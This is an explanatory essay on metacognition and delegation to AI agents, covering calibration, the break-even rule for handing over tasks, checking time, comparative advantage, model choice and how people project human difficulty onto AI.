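# Metacognition as a skill for managing AI systems

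## What does metacognition have to do with managing AI?

Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking and adjusting it based on what one notices. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mainly in learners and in people taking memory tests. More recently, researchers who study how people use computers have applied the idea to people who direct AI systems. These people do less of the work themselves and spend more of their time deciding what they want, who or what should produce it, and whether the result is good enough.

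Suppose an analyst has until Friday to write a report on whether her company should open an office in Warsaw. The report needs wage figures from public statistics, a summary of Polish employment law, a few charts, a judgement on whether the company's managers would tolerate a second office, and a recommendation. She has an AI agent, and a colleague who used to work in Warsaw is free for a day. She could give the figures to the agent and the law to the colleague, or the reverse, or do everything herself. She has to decide based on what she believes about the report, the colleague, the agent and herself, and some of those beliefs will be wrong.

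An AI agent here is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser or a spreadsheet to carry out a task with many steps, checking in with a person only now and then. The analyst's beliefs therefore matter more than they would with a chatbot that answers one question at a time. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) points out that people have fewer chances to step in when a system works alone for longer, so more depends on the first instructions and on the checking afterwards.

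### Monitoring and control

The developmental psychologist John Flavell popularised the concept of metacognition in the late 1970s, while studying how children become aware of their own thinking. Later researchers mostly use the model from Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), which divides thinking into two levels. The object level carries out tasks such as reading, remembering and calculating. The meta-level maintains a running model of the object level. Information passes between them in both directions, which Nelson and Narens compare to the two ends of a telephone handset. Monitoring is like listening, because the meta-level receives information about how the work is going. Control is like speaking, because the meta-level starts the work, lets it continue, changes it or stops it.

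Control depends on monitoring for information about whether the work is succeeding, and monitoring changes nothing without control. An analyst is monitoring when she realises that she has read a paragraph of the Polish labour code three times and still cannot explain it. She exercises control when she gives the section to somebody else. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, a paper on how professionals delegate predictions to an AI, treats delegation as a control decision of this kind, based on a person's judgement of how likely they are to succeed.

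Monitoring can guide what people do even when it is very inaccurate. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, college students studied each item on a list for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure they would get it 100% right on the test. They then recalled 49% of the items. Most likely, the students felt they had learned an item long before they actually had, though Nelson and Narens also wanted the role of motivation investigated.

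Metaknowledge is a person's knowledge of which tasks they can do well and which they cannot, and it carries over from one task to the next. An analyst who knows she is quick with statistics and slow with legal prose can plan for this at the start of the week instead of discovering it near the end.

Delegation also needs a definition, because researchers use the word for quite different acts. Here it means handing a task, with some authority over how it is done, to another person or to an AI system. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds to this the transfer of responsibility and accountability, and clear limits on each party's role. An analyst who asks the agent for ten possible headings and then writes her own has consulted it rather than delegated to it, because she has kept the decision. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026)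 makes the same distinction, but in its experiment, as in many others, "delegation" means accepting a single answer from an AI instead of giving one's own. Accepting one answer hands over much less than giving an agent an afternoon's work, so results about one may not apply to the other.

### What the task requires, what I can do, what this system can do

To divide up the report, the analyst has to make three judgements. The first is what each part requires, which takes ordinary expertise about reports. The legal summary, for instance, has to reflect the law now in force, not just sound like law. The second is what she can do herself. The third is what this particular agent can do. For that she needs a mental model of the AI, meaning her beliefs about what it does well, where it fails and how it responds to instructions. Knowing her own job well does not give her this model, because what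 AI can and cannot do does not match what people consider easy or hard.

Only a user's judgement of her own ability is metacognition in the strict sense. *The difference between metacognition and mindreading*, a brain-imaging study, reserves the word for monitoring one's own learning and uses "mindreading" for monitoring someone else's. Mindreading, also called mentalizing or theory of mind, is the ability to infer what another agent knows, wants or has misunderstood. Judging an AI agent resembles this. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, explain why by contrasting a language model with a notebook. A notebook does nothing of its own accord, so using it well depends on knowing the limits of one's own memory. A language model produces text that its user did not foresee, and when it goes wrong, she has to work out what information it was missing. She can do that without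 deciding whether the system has a mind.

Riedl and Weidmann also have data on whether the skills are distinct. They analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older language models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People's ability alone correlated only moderately with their ability with AI, at 0.34 in the main analysis and 0.64 among people who had answered twice as many questions alone. A language model then rated people's prompts for signs that they were keeping track of what the AI knew. People with higher ratings tended to do better with AI, but not reliably better alone. This contrast is not strong, as the interval around the difference only just excludes zero. The ratings also come from the prompts themselves, so a clear prompt might earn both a high rating and a good reply even if the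 person wasn't tracking what the AI knew. The study did not measure how well people judged their own ability, so it distinguishes solving problems from working with an AI, which is close to the distinction at issue here but not the same.

*Knowing (Not) to Know* gives a clearer sign that people's judgements of themselves and of an AI can change independently. In one of its experiments, 149 German estate agents had to predict the asking prices of flats, either themselves or by delegating to an AI. Some first saw an explanation of how the AI weighed features such as floor area. Their confidence in their own predictions averaged 44%, compared with 54% among those who saw no explanation, but the two groups' estimates of the AI's accuracy did not differ significantly.

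Researchers put all this under one heading partly because the word "metacognition" has always been used loosely. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* counts explaining behaviour through beliefs and desires as explicit metacognition, whether the behaviour is one's own or another person's. There is also some evidence that understanding one's own mind and understanding other people's draw on the same mental resources, though the question is still open. *The future of metacognition research* notes that children begin to report confidence in their own answers at around four or five, about when they begin to pass tests of theory of mind. It also notes that people's confidence ratings become less accurate when a second task occupies their mindreading, but not when they do an equally demanding task of another kind. But the review calls the developmental evidence indirect, and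 *Inferences regarding oneself and others in the human brain* (Suzuki, 2022) discusses a study that points to separate regions of the prefrontal cortex for the two abilities.

A better reason is that the decision itself needs both judgements. An analyst's weakness in employment law is no reason to give the section to the agent if the agent is worse. *Knowing (Not) to Know* holds that people mostly don't make this comparison, and hand over a task when they feel unable to do it, whatever they think of the AI. Biswas and colleagues found nearly the reverse among 240 people who worked with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Beliefs about the AI's accuracy drove their delegation more than self-confidence did. The set-ups may explain much of the disagreement. Participants in the Biswas study got feedback during the tasks, whereas the estate agents in *Knowing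 (Not) to Know* learned nothing about anyone's accuracy until the end, and people with no evidence about a system have little but their self-confidence to go on.

*SCAN* (2026), a framework for dividing tasks between people and generative AI, uses the term most broadly, describing metacognition in such settings as distributed across the person and the AI. That seems too broad, because whether an output is reliable is a question about the output. Calling the answer metacognition hides the fact that someone can understand her own thinking very well and still misjudge the system.

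### Where the demands fall

Several of these works draw on a framework from Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues (2024), in *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*. They compare the user of generative AI to a manager who delegates to a team, and they say the user needs metacognition for prompting, evaluating output, and choosing what they call an automation strategy.

Prompting forces people to state what they would otherwise leave unsaid. Someone writing to a senior colleague adopts the right tone without thinking about it, but to get the same email from an AI, she has to recognize that tone is one of her goals and put it into words. Often she also has to break the task into smaller ones. Working out what to do about a poor reply is harder. The prompt may have been vague, the settings may have been wrong, the system may be generally bad at this sort of task, or it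 might have done better on a second try, since the same prompt can yield different outputs. Each explanation calls for a different next step, and to choose one, the user must judge her own prompting and the system at the same time. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a study in which people without expertise tried to improve a chatbot by rewriting its instructions. Some kept avoiding effective kinds of prompts even after the interviewer had shown them that those prompts worked.

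Evaluating AI output depends on knowing how well one can judge it. An analyst who cannot tell an accurate summary of Polish law from one that only sounds plausible needs at least to know that she cannot. Tankelevitch and colleagues give reasons to expect people to misjudge this ability. Generated text is long, and in experiments on reasoning problems, people settled for answers they were less sure of as the effort grew. The text also arrives quickly and reads smoothly, and people judge an answer more likely to be correct when it appears sooner after the question. AI systems may make errors that no human writer would, so experience of checking colleagues' work is an imperfect guide. For some outputs, such as emails, there may also be no agreed measure of quality that people can use to correct their confidence.

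A person's automation strategy is their choice of whether, when and how to use AI in their work. It requires a sense of where AI would help, realistic confidence in their ability to do the task with and without it, and a willingness to change habits. In the studies that Tankelevitch and colleagues review, some programmers turned off automatic suggestions from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and used it only for repetitive code or when they were short of ideas. Some students did worse, repeatedly editing suggestions and then abandoning them.

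Tankelevitch and colleagues make a conceptual argument and ran no experiment to test it. They use the psychology of metacognition to interpret other people's studies, many of them small and about programming. They acknowledge that research measuring and manipulating users' self-confidence with generative AI was still missing, and their evidence on confidence and reliance came from older kinds of AI, such as systems that advise on chess moves. Their interpretation is plausible, but the studies usually allow other explanations. Someone who sticks to a bad prompt, for example, may lack flexibility or may have had too little feedback to learn from, as they recognize. They also concede that breaking a task into parts is not purely metacognitive. In discussing evaluation, they keep to the strict sense of metacognition and treat confidence in the system as a separate matter. But that confidence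 is relevant to the automation strategy, since people can't know where AI would help without knowing something about AI. Kewenig and colleagues have since tested one part of the framework, stating goals and breaking down tasks, in an experiment with 297 workers.

### Calibration and discrimination

"Well-adjusted" confidence, a recurring requirement in the framework, covers two things, and a person can have either without the other. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success rate, so that things believed 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Discrimination, which psychologists also call resolution or sensitivity, is the ability to tell cases that will succeed from those that will fail, whatever the average confidence.

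Suppose the analyst has ten tasks she could give the agent, and the agent would succeed at six. She estimates a 60% chance of success for each task. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help her choose which tasks to delegate. Her colleague estimates 90% for each of the six tasks the agent can do and 50% for each of the four it can't. His average forecast is 74%, so he is overconfident by 14 points, but he ranks every success above every failure.

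| | Forecast for the six tasks the agent can do | Forecast for the four it cannot do | Average forecast | Successes when six tasks go to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 60% | 60% | 60% | 3.6 on average |
| Colleague | 90% | 50% | 74% | 6 |

Calibration still matters because most people do not delegate a fixed number of tasks, but whichever ones seem likely enough to succeed. They need discrimination to rank the tasks and calibration to decide where in the ranking to stop. If the colleague delegates anything he thinks has at least an even chance of success, he gives all ten tasks to the agent and four of them fail.

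Both ideas apply equally to forecasts about oneself, and they must be measured separately. The obvious way to measure discrimination is a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy. But Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition* that this correlation also reflects how people use the rating scale, such as a general preference for high numbers.

The experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know* show how far off professionals can be on either count. The estate agents who saw no explanation were poorly calibrated. They expected 54% of their price predictions to fall within a tenth of the asking price, but only 11% did. In the other experiment, 200 people who worked in finance and insurance judged whether borrowers had repaid their loans. The researchers had sorted the loans by difficulty using the results of a separate group, which was right 81% of the time on the easier loans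 and 46% on the harder ones. Participants who saw no explanation of the AI gave their own predictions an average confidence of 70% on the easier loans and 68% on the harder ones. That difference of about two points is too small to be much use in deciding which loans to pass to the AI. Among participants who saw the explanation, the difference was five points.

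## When does handing over a task pay, and who should get it?

Forecasting an agent's chance of success only helps someone who knows how high that chance needs to be. For a single task, that depends on two lengths of time. Let H be the time the analyst would need to do the task herself, and C the time she spends instructing the agent and checking its work. Let p be the chance that the work is usable. If she tries the agent first, she spends C whatever happens, and with probability 1 − p she then has to do the task herself as well. Her expected time is

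C + (1 − p)H

which is less than H whenever

p > C/H.

The agent's own working time does not appear, on the assumption that she does something else while it runs.

Suppose a table of Polish wages would take her two hours by hand, and instructing the agent and checking its table would take half an hour. The agent is worth using if it succeeds more than one time in four. A summary of employment law would take her four hours, but instructing the agent and checking its version would take three, because she would have to read most of the statute. Here the agent has to succeed more than three times in four. It could be equally good at both jobs and still be worth using for only one. The difference comes from the checking time, which is the time a person needs to decide whether delegated work is good enough to use.

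Ethan Mollick, a business school professor at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the same trade-off the "Equation of Agentic Work" in *Management as AI superpower* (January 2026), a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing. His "Human Baseline Time" is H, and his "AI Process Time" is C plus any waiting. His figures come from *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on realistic tasks from many occupations. Experts took an average of seven hours to do a task and an hour to check an AI's version, and judges rated GPT-5.2's work as good as an expert's or better 72% of the time. Mollick writes that someone who tried the AI on every task and redid the failures would save three hours on average.

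On those numbers, the expected time is 1 + 0.28 × 7 = 2.96 hours, so the saving should be just over four hours rather than three. Mollick may have reported the three hours that remain instead of the four saved, allowed another hour for writing the prompt, or used more exact times than he printed. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, gives GDPval's averages as 404 minutes for the task and 109 for the review. With those times and a 72% success rate, the saving is 182 minutes, almost exactly three hours. The third explanation therefore seems the most likely, since it requires only that Mollick rounded 109 minutes down to an hour. The more exact times also raise the success rate at which delegation breaks even from 14% to 27%, though 72% is far above either.

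The 72% is only a rough estimate of p. A report judged worse than an expert's may still be good enough to use, so p could be higher. But GDPval's tasks came with finished instructions and reference files, which somebody has to produce at work.

### What it is worth to know the system

Someone who knows only an agent's average success rate has to treat all tasks alike. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use coding agents, can be used to estimate what better knowledge would save. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that from August to mid-October its agents succeeded without human help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and at 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users.

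This example assumes three values that don't come from OpenAI: both kinds of task take a researcher three hours, instructing the agent and checking its work take one hour, and the two kinds are equally common. Handing over a task then saves time only if the agent succeeds more than a third of the time. If the agent tries first, a monitoring task takes the researcher an average of 1 + 0.21 × 3 = 1.63 hours, and a serving-code task takes 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.25 hours. A researcher who hands over everything spends an average of 2.44 hours per task, compared with 2.32 for one who hands over only the monitoring.

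Knowing the difference therefore saves only about seven and a half minutes per task, but the same calculation gives very different savings for other values of C.

| Time to instruct and check | Do everything oneself | Hand over everything | Hand over only monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 3.00 | 1.94 | 2.07 |
| 1 hour | 3.00 | 2.44 | 2.32 |
| 1.5 hours | 3.00 | 2.94 | 2.57 |
| 2 hours | 3.00 | 3.44 | 2.82 |
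| 2.5 hours | 3.00 | 3.94 | 3.07 |

When checking is quick, even an agent that fails three times in four is worth trying, so the researcher can hand over everything without knowing which tasks suit it. When checking takes nearly as long as the work, she should hand over nothing. Between these extremes, it helps to know the system, especially when its average success rate is close to break-even. If checking takes an hour and a half, that knowledge saves her more than 22 minutes a task. Being wrong about the system can be worse than knowing nothing about it. If checking takes one hour, a researcher who had the two kinds of task backwards and handed over only the serving code would average 3.13 hours a task, more than if she had never used the agent.

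OpenAI also estimated success by task length, again according to EconoTimes. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Multiplying the success rate (p) by the time a person would need (H) gives the longest that instructing and checking can take before delegation stops saving time. Taking three and six hours as typical lengths, that limit rose from about 41 minutes to 83 for the shorter tasks, and from 47 minutes to 126 for the longer ones. The longer tasks therefore allow more time for checking, but they probably also need more of it because agents fail at them more often.

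These percentages describe tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and OpenAI warns that the kinds of tasks they chose may have changed over the period. If researchers don't hand over tasks they expect agents to fail, the success rate on all tasks would be lower than the reported one.

### Costs that the simple rule leaves out

The rule assumes that a failed draft saves no time, but often the person can repair it. If repair takes R hours, with R less than H, the expected time falls to C + (1 − p)R. Lijo shows how much repair time matters for GPT-5, an older model whose work GDPval's judges preferred to the expert's 39% of the time. Trying the AI first makes experts 1.12 times as fast if they must completely redo every failed draft, and 3.56 times as fast if repairs take no time. Because the expert still spends 109 minutes reviewing each draft, even a flawless and instantaneous AI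 would raise the upper figure only to 3.7.

The rule also assumes that the person recognises bad work. If she sometimes accepts a draft with an error in it, the expected time becomes C + (1 − p)H + mL, where m is the chance of a missed error and L is the time lost to it later. People make mistakes in their own work too, so m should count only the additional errors that come from delegating. L is often hard to estimate, and Lijo suggests calculating how large it would have to be for delegation to stop saving time. This threshold is the time saved per task divided by the additional errors per task. In the monitoring example, the agent saves 1.37 hours per task. If five more tasks in a hundred end with an undetected error, delegation saves time as long as the time lost to each error is less than about 27 hours.

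Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task they had picked because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer takes less than about 47 minutes to put right, and few wrong recommendations to a client can be fixed that quickly.

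A person also has to decide how long to check an agent's work. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of still having missed an existing error shrinks exponentially with time. The person should stop once an error is so unlikely to remain that searching further would take more time than it would be expected to save. In his example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, while missing it wastes ten hours, so the person should stop when the chance of a remaining error is about 0.85%. That means about twelve minutes of checking if the agent makes errors in a tenth of its drafts, and less than one minute if it makes them in a hundredth. The share of finished drafts that contain errors is the same in both cases, so a better agent saves the person time but doesn't make the finished work more reliable until it is good enough to need no checking.

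Poor calibration wastes time. In Lijo's model, someone who believes that an error-prone agent is ten times as reliable as it is will check for about twelve minutes less per task, but will lose 33.5 minutes once the additional errors are counted. Someone who believes it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only seven minutes. When in doubt, it is therefore better to trust too little. The exact numbers depend on the assumed shape of the search, but Lijo proves that for any shape, excessive trust never leads to more checking or fewer missed errors. He also tested an AI model as the checker. When he told it that 3% of drafts contained an error and the true rate was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40. When he told it the true rate, no wrong figures got through. However, the AI checker mostly checked everything or nothing, where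 the model predicts a gradual change, and the experiment is not evidence about how people behave.

If the analyst cannot judge Polish law, she gains nothing by checking the summary, however long she spends on it. Her only decision is whether to delegate the summary to this agent.

An agent that fails can try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the average total for retrying until one succeeds is C/p. This is less than H when p > C/H, the same condition as before. By this calculation, GPT-5 would make GDPval's experts 1.39 times as fast, compared with 1.12 times for a single try.

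Attempts are rarely independent, though, because a failure is also evidence about the agent. Suppose a researcher has a new sort of task and thinks it equally likely that the agent succeeds at such tasks 79% of the time or 25% of the time. Her first estimate is 52%. It should fall to 37% after one failure and 29% after two. With H at three hours and C at one, the break-even success rate is 33%, so she should try twice and then do the task herself. Even two attempts may be too many, because a 25% success rate can mean either that each attempt works a quarter of the time or that the agent can always do a quarter of the tasks and never the others. In the second case, retrying a failed task will not work. On the other hand, C is smaller the second time because the instructions already exist, and the failed draft may show what they lacked.

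**Irreversible actions.** So far the person checks the work before it has any effect. That is no longer true of an agent that sends an email to a client, deletes files or pays an invoice. If each failure does damage worth D hours, the expected time is C + (1 − p)(H + D), and delegation pays only when

p > (C + D)/(H + D).

If H is three hours, C is one hour and a failure does no damage, the threshold is 33%. If a failure does thirty hours' worth of damage, the threshold rises to 94%. Usually the sensible response is to split the task, so that the agent prepares the payment and a person approves it. This adds a few minutes to C and removes most of D. Averages are also a poor guide to rare, very large losses. A company that makes thousands of small delegations can expect good and bad luck to even out, but it may not survive a single delegation that loses its customer database.

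**Skills one wants to keep.** The rule deals with one task at a time, but a task can also be worth doing for the practice. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how delegation affects skill. A person has many similar tasks and does some alone and delegates the rest. Her skill grows when she works alone and declines when she delegates, and she delegates more whenever the AI's results are better than her own. This feedback loop has two stable outcomes, and small differences at the start can determine whether she ends up highly skilled and delegating nothing or with no skill and delegating everything.

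In Huang and Vishnoi's standard example, the AI's skill is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a person starts at the same level and delegates more than a third of her tasks, her skill falls towards zero. If she delegates less than a third, she recovers full skill. A better AI makes the loss more likely because it outperforms more people. But if she fixes the delegated share in advance, whatever the results, the model has only one outcome, in which she keeps some skill as long as she does some of the work herself. Huang and Vishnoi use the model to illustrate the kinds of pattern that can arise and did not fit it to data on real people, so the threshold of a third has no practical meaning. The mechanism is still plausible, and it affects the simple rule, because someone who loses skill takes longer to do the task herself, which makes delegation look even better, and she also becomes worse at checking.

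Sometimes the person could not or would not do the task herself, so there is no H to save. For example, students in a startup class that Mollick taught built working prototypes with AI, though few had ever written code. In such cases, handing over the task is worthwhile if the chance of a usable result, multiplied by the result's value, exceeds the value of the time spent instructing the AI and checking its work.

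### A colleague, an agent or oneself

Most jobs have some parts that an agent can take over and some that it cannot. For *The Delegation Divide* (2026), Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had two language models rate 18,796 descriptions of work tasks by how much of each task a current AI agent could do. Weighted by world employment, 35.2% of task time was at least partly delegable, but only 2.5% was fully delegable. A blind human rating of 300 tasks agreed well with the models' ratings. These are judgements of what is technically possible, and nobody tested them by having an agent do the work. The ratings also include reasons why a task cannot be fully delegated. It may require a body, personal trust, or access to systems an agent can't normally reach, or the law may require a human to sign. No increase in p removes a legal duty to sign, which is one reason people usually delegate parts of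 a task and keep the rest.

When several workers are available, giving each part of a task to whoever does it best can be a mistake. The theory of comparative advantage, which economists developed to explain trade between countries, shows why. Suppose the analyst's company now wants to compare several cities, and she and her colleague have twelve hours each. She is faster than he is at both kinds of work.

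| | One wage table | One legal summary | Wage tables given up per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 2 hours | 4 hours | 2 |
| Colleague | 6 hours | 6 hours | 1 |

They need two legal summaries and as many wage tables as possible. If she writes the summaries because she is quicker at them, she has four hours left, enough for two tables, and he makes two more, for a total of four. If he writes the summaries, she makes six tables. He should do the legal work even though he is slower at it, because the company loses fewer tables for each hour he spends on it than for each hour she does.

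Suppose the analyst replaces the colleague with an AI agent that succeeds nine times out of ten at either job, and the checking times stay the same. On average, a table then takes 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 hours of her own time, and a summary takes 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.4. She can run a second copy of the agent, so an hour spent on law takes nothing away from the tables, and she doesn't need to use comparative advantage to decide which job the agent should specialise in. She can apply the simple rule to each job separately, and by that rule she should hand over both. In twelve hours she gets two summaries and seven tables.

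Her own time remains scarce. Mollick similarly observes that management used to assume talent was limited and expensive, whereas AI talent is "abundant and cheap", and he concludes that the scarce thing is knowing what to ask for. In this example, though, time for checking is at least as scarce. If more work is waiting than she can check, she should rank the jobs by how much usable work she gets for each hour she puts in. For tables, half an hour of instructing and checking yields on average 1.8 hours' worth of usable work, or 3.6 hours for each hour she puts in. For summaries the figure is 1.2, so she should put the tables first, however good the agent is at law.

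We can use the same numbers to see which improvement would help most. An agent that never failed at legal summaries would save her 24 minutes on each, while one that quoted the relevant article beside every statement would save her an hour and a half by halving the time she needs.

Suppose the colleague is available after all, and she can rely on his summaries without rereading the statute. She should then give him the law and the agent the tables, and in twelve hours they would produce two summaries and seventeen tables. The agent is also good at summarizing the law, but he should do it because the agent's summaries take a long time to check. It is a strong assumption that a colleague's work needs no checking, but it is often reasonable if he knows the subject, checks his own work and will answer for mistakes.

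AI labour is not always cheap enough for this reasoning to hold. EconoTimes reports that, at list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Anyone with a fixed budget or a usage limit has to consider what other work the agent could do instead, so comparative advantage applies again.

### Which model?

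The analyst may also have several AI models to choose from. Testing organisations publish rankings that combine results from many tests into a single score, but she can't necessarily just choose the model at the top.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models for the research group Epoch AI on tasks from Epoch's own work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's general index and are roughly tied there. But when Epoch graded their work by the standard it applies to employees, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task. The tie on the index is therefore misleading for a company whose work resembles Epoch's, but the 17-point gap may be just as misleading for other companies, because it comes from one organisation's tasks and idea of good work.

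A model can also lead overall but trail in the one field that matters to the user. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. Using a different set of tests, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall but was poor at software engineering.

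The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports a more extreme case. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts that Google model at the top of the firm's index with 59 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had only 46 when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the index's current version a day earlier, but it scored higher on the firm's test of office work with documents and analysis, with 1678 to Gemini 4 Carbon's 1609. An analyst who chose by overall ranking would have passed over a better model for her report because it did worse on other kinds of work.

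Models also differ in how often they guess when they lack the answer, which Artificial Analysis measures with factual questions on many topics. In October the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models did not all run at the same effort setting, but that seems unlikely to explain such a wide range. Avoiding guesses counts for only 5% of the index, so it has little influence on the overall ranking. Argon, which guessed least, scored 50 points in October, when the leader scored 58.

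For someone who delegates, how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose one model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest. It gives 88 answers, of which 18 are wrong, and its user has to check all 88 to find the errors. Another model answers only 60 correctly but guesses wrongly on just 4% of the rest. It gives 62 answers, of which about two are wrong, and declines to answer the other 38. Its user can look up those 38 and spend little time checking the others. The 70 and 60 are invented, and the test covers only factual questions. An agent that can look facts up may also need to guess less often.

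Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that developers should measure and publish a profile of each model's uneven abilities. A profile would help the analyst rule out models that are weak at her kind of work, but she would still have to test the rest on her own tasks. If two models succeed at 82% and 65% of her tasks, a gap as large as the one at Epoch, a trial of twenty tasks each will often fail to show the difference. To detect it reliably, she would need about a hundred tasks for each model, or somewhat fewer if both do the same ones. By then there may well be a new version. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) named two models as the leaders, and only three weeks later Hong tested their successors. She can collect some of the evidence with little extra work by recording how the model did on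 each draft she checks as part of her job.

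## How do people judge what an AI can do?

An analyst who records how her agent did on each draft still has to decide what each result implies about the next task. Suppose the agent adds up a short column of wages incorrectly. If a colleague had made that mistake, she would hesitate to give him anything harder. The same inference is sound for the agent only if it has the most trouble with tasks that people find hard, which is often not the case.

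### Projecting human difficulty

Human projection means assuming that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, break the habit down into two assumptions. Under the first, each worker has a single level of ability and each task has a single level of difficulty. Abler workers do better at every task, and everyone does worse at harder ones. The second assumption concerns how hard a person takes a task to be for the AI:

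perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

λ measures how much a person projects, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully, ignoring what the AI itself finds hard).

The first assumption explains why failing an easy task harms a reputation so much. Suppose the analyst has a new colleague who is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong workers succeed at 99% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and weak workers at 90% and 20%. A weak worker is ten times as likely as a strong one to fail an easy task, but only twice as likely to fail a hard one.

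| What she sees him do | Chance that he is strong | Chance that he succeeds at the next hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% |
| Fail an easy task | 9% | 24% |
| Fail a hard task | 33% | 33% |
| Succeed at an easy task | 52% | 41% |
| Succeed at a hard task | 75% | 50% |

This reasoning works for judging people, and the designers of school tests use similar models to estimate pupils' ability. But it misleads when an AI fails easy tasks as often as hard ones, because a success or failure is then equally strong evidence of the AI's ability whether the task was easy or hard.

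Dreyfuss and Raux found such an AI in the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. They gave it 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. It missed roughly one problem in five at every level of difficulty, including problems that almost no adults missed.

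In an experiment with small payments for accurate estimates, 911 participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving particular problems, and another 222 estimated a random person's chance. The estimates for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest. Compared with its actual results, they were too high on easy problems and too low on hard ones.

For every ten points of difficulty, participants' estimates fell by about 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 for a person. This could mean they projected only about half of human difficulty onto the AI. But they also thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics in general, and anyone who expects a worker to be very good will expect less difference between easy and hard problems. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, estimates for a person fell by 3.5 points,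 almost the same as for ChatGPT. Participants may therefore have projected more than half of human difficulty onto the AI.

Participants then saw one result on another problem and could revise their estimate. For every ten points of difficulty, a success raised their estimate for ChatGPT by about 1.6 points more, and a failure lowered it by about 0.8 points less. To explain why difficulty had a weaker effect after failures, Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also learn directly from similar tasks. The problem they were predicting was always hard, so a failure on another hard problem may have seemed especially relevant.

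### All or nothing

Projection also makes it hard to divide work between people and an AI. Suppose the analyst thinks of ability as a single quantity and gives the agent only hard tasks. If the agent does better at them than her colleague, she will conclude that it is also better at easy tasks and hand those over. If it does worse, she will take everything back. After that she sees no more results from the agent, so nothing can correct her opinion.

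Dreyfuss and Raux prove a version of this for a person who projects fully and knows how good people are at each task. Using the AI for only one of two kinds of task is never a stable choice, even when it would give the best results. Using it for neither is always stable, because a person who never tries the AI can keep believing it is bad. In an extension of the model where the AI improves over time, people start using it too late and then use it for too much.

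An experiment tested the theory with a task in which the best choice was to give easy problems to people and hard ones to the AI. People succeeded on 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each. Participants went through 60 problems, half easy and half hard. For each problem, they chose either the AI or a random person to do it, then saw whether their choice succeeded. At the end, they decided who should do ten more problems of each kind.

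For 59 participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a human-like logo, and its answers appeared as if someone were typing. The other 58 had the same AI, but their instructions called it a "black box" and avoided comparing it to a human. At the end, 34% of the Morgan group gave the AI both the easy and the hard problems, compared with 15% of the black-box group. The best division was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group chose.

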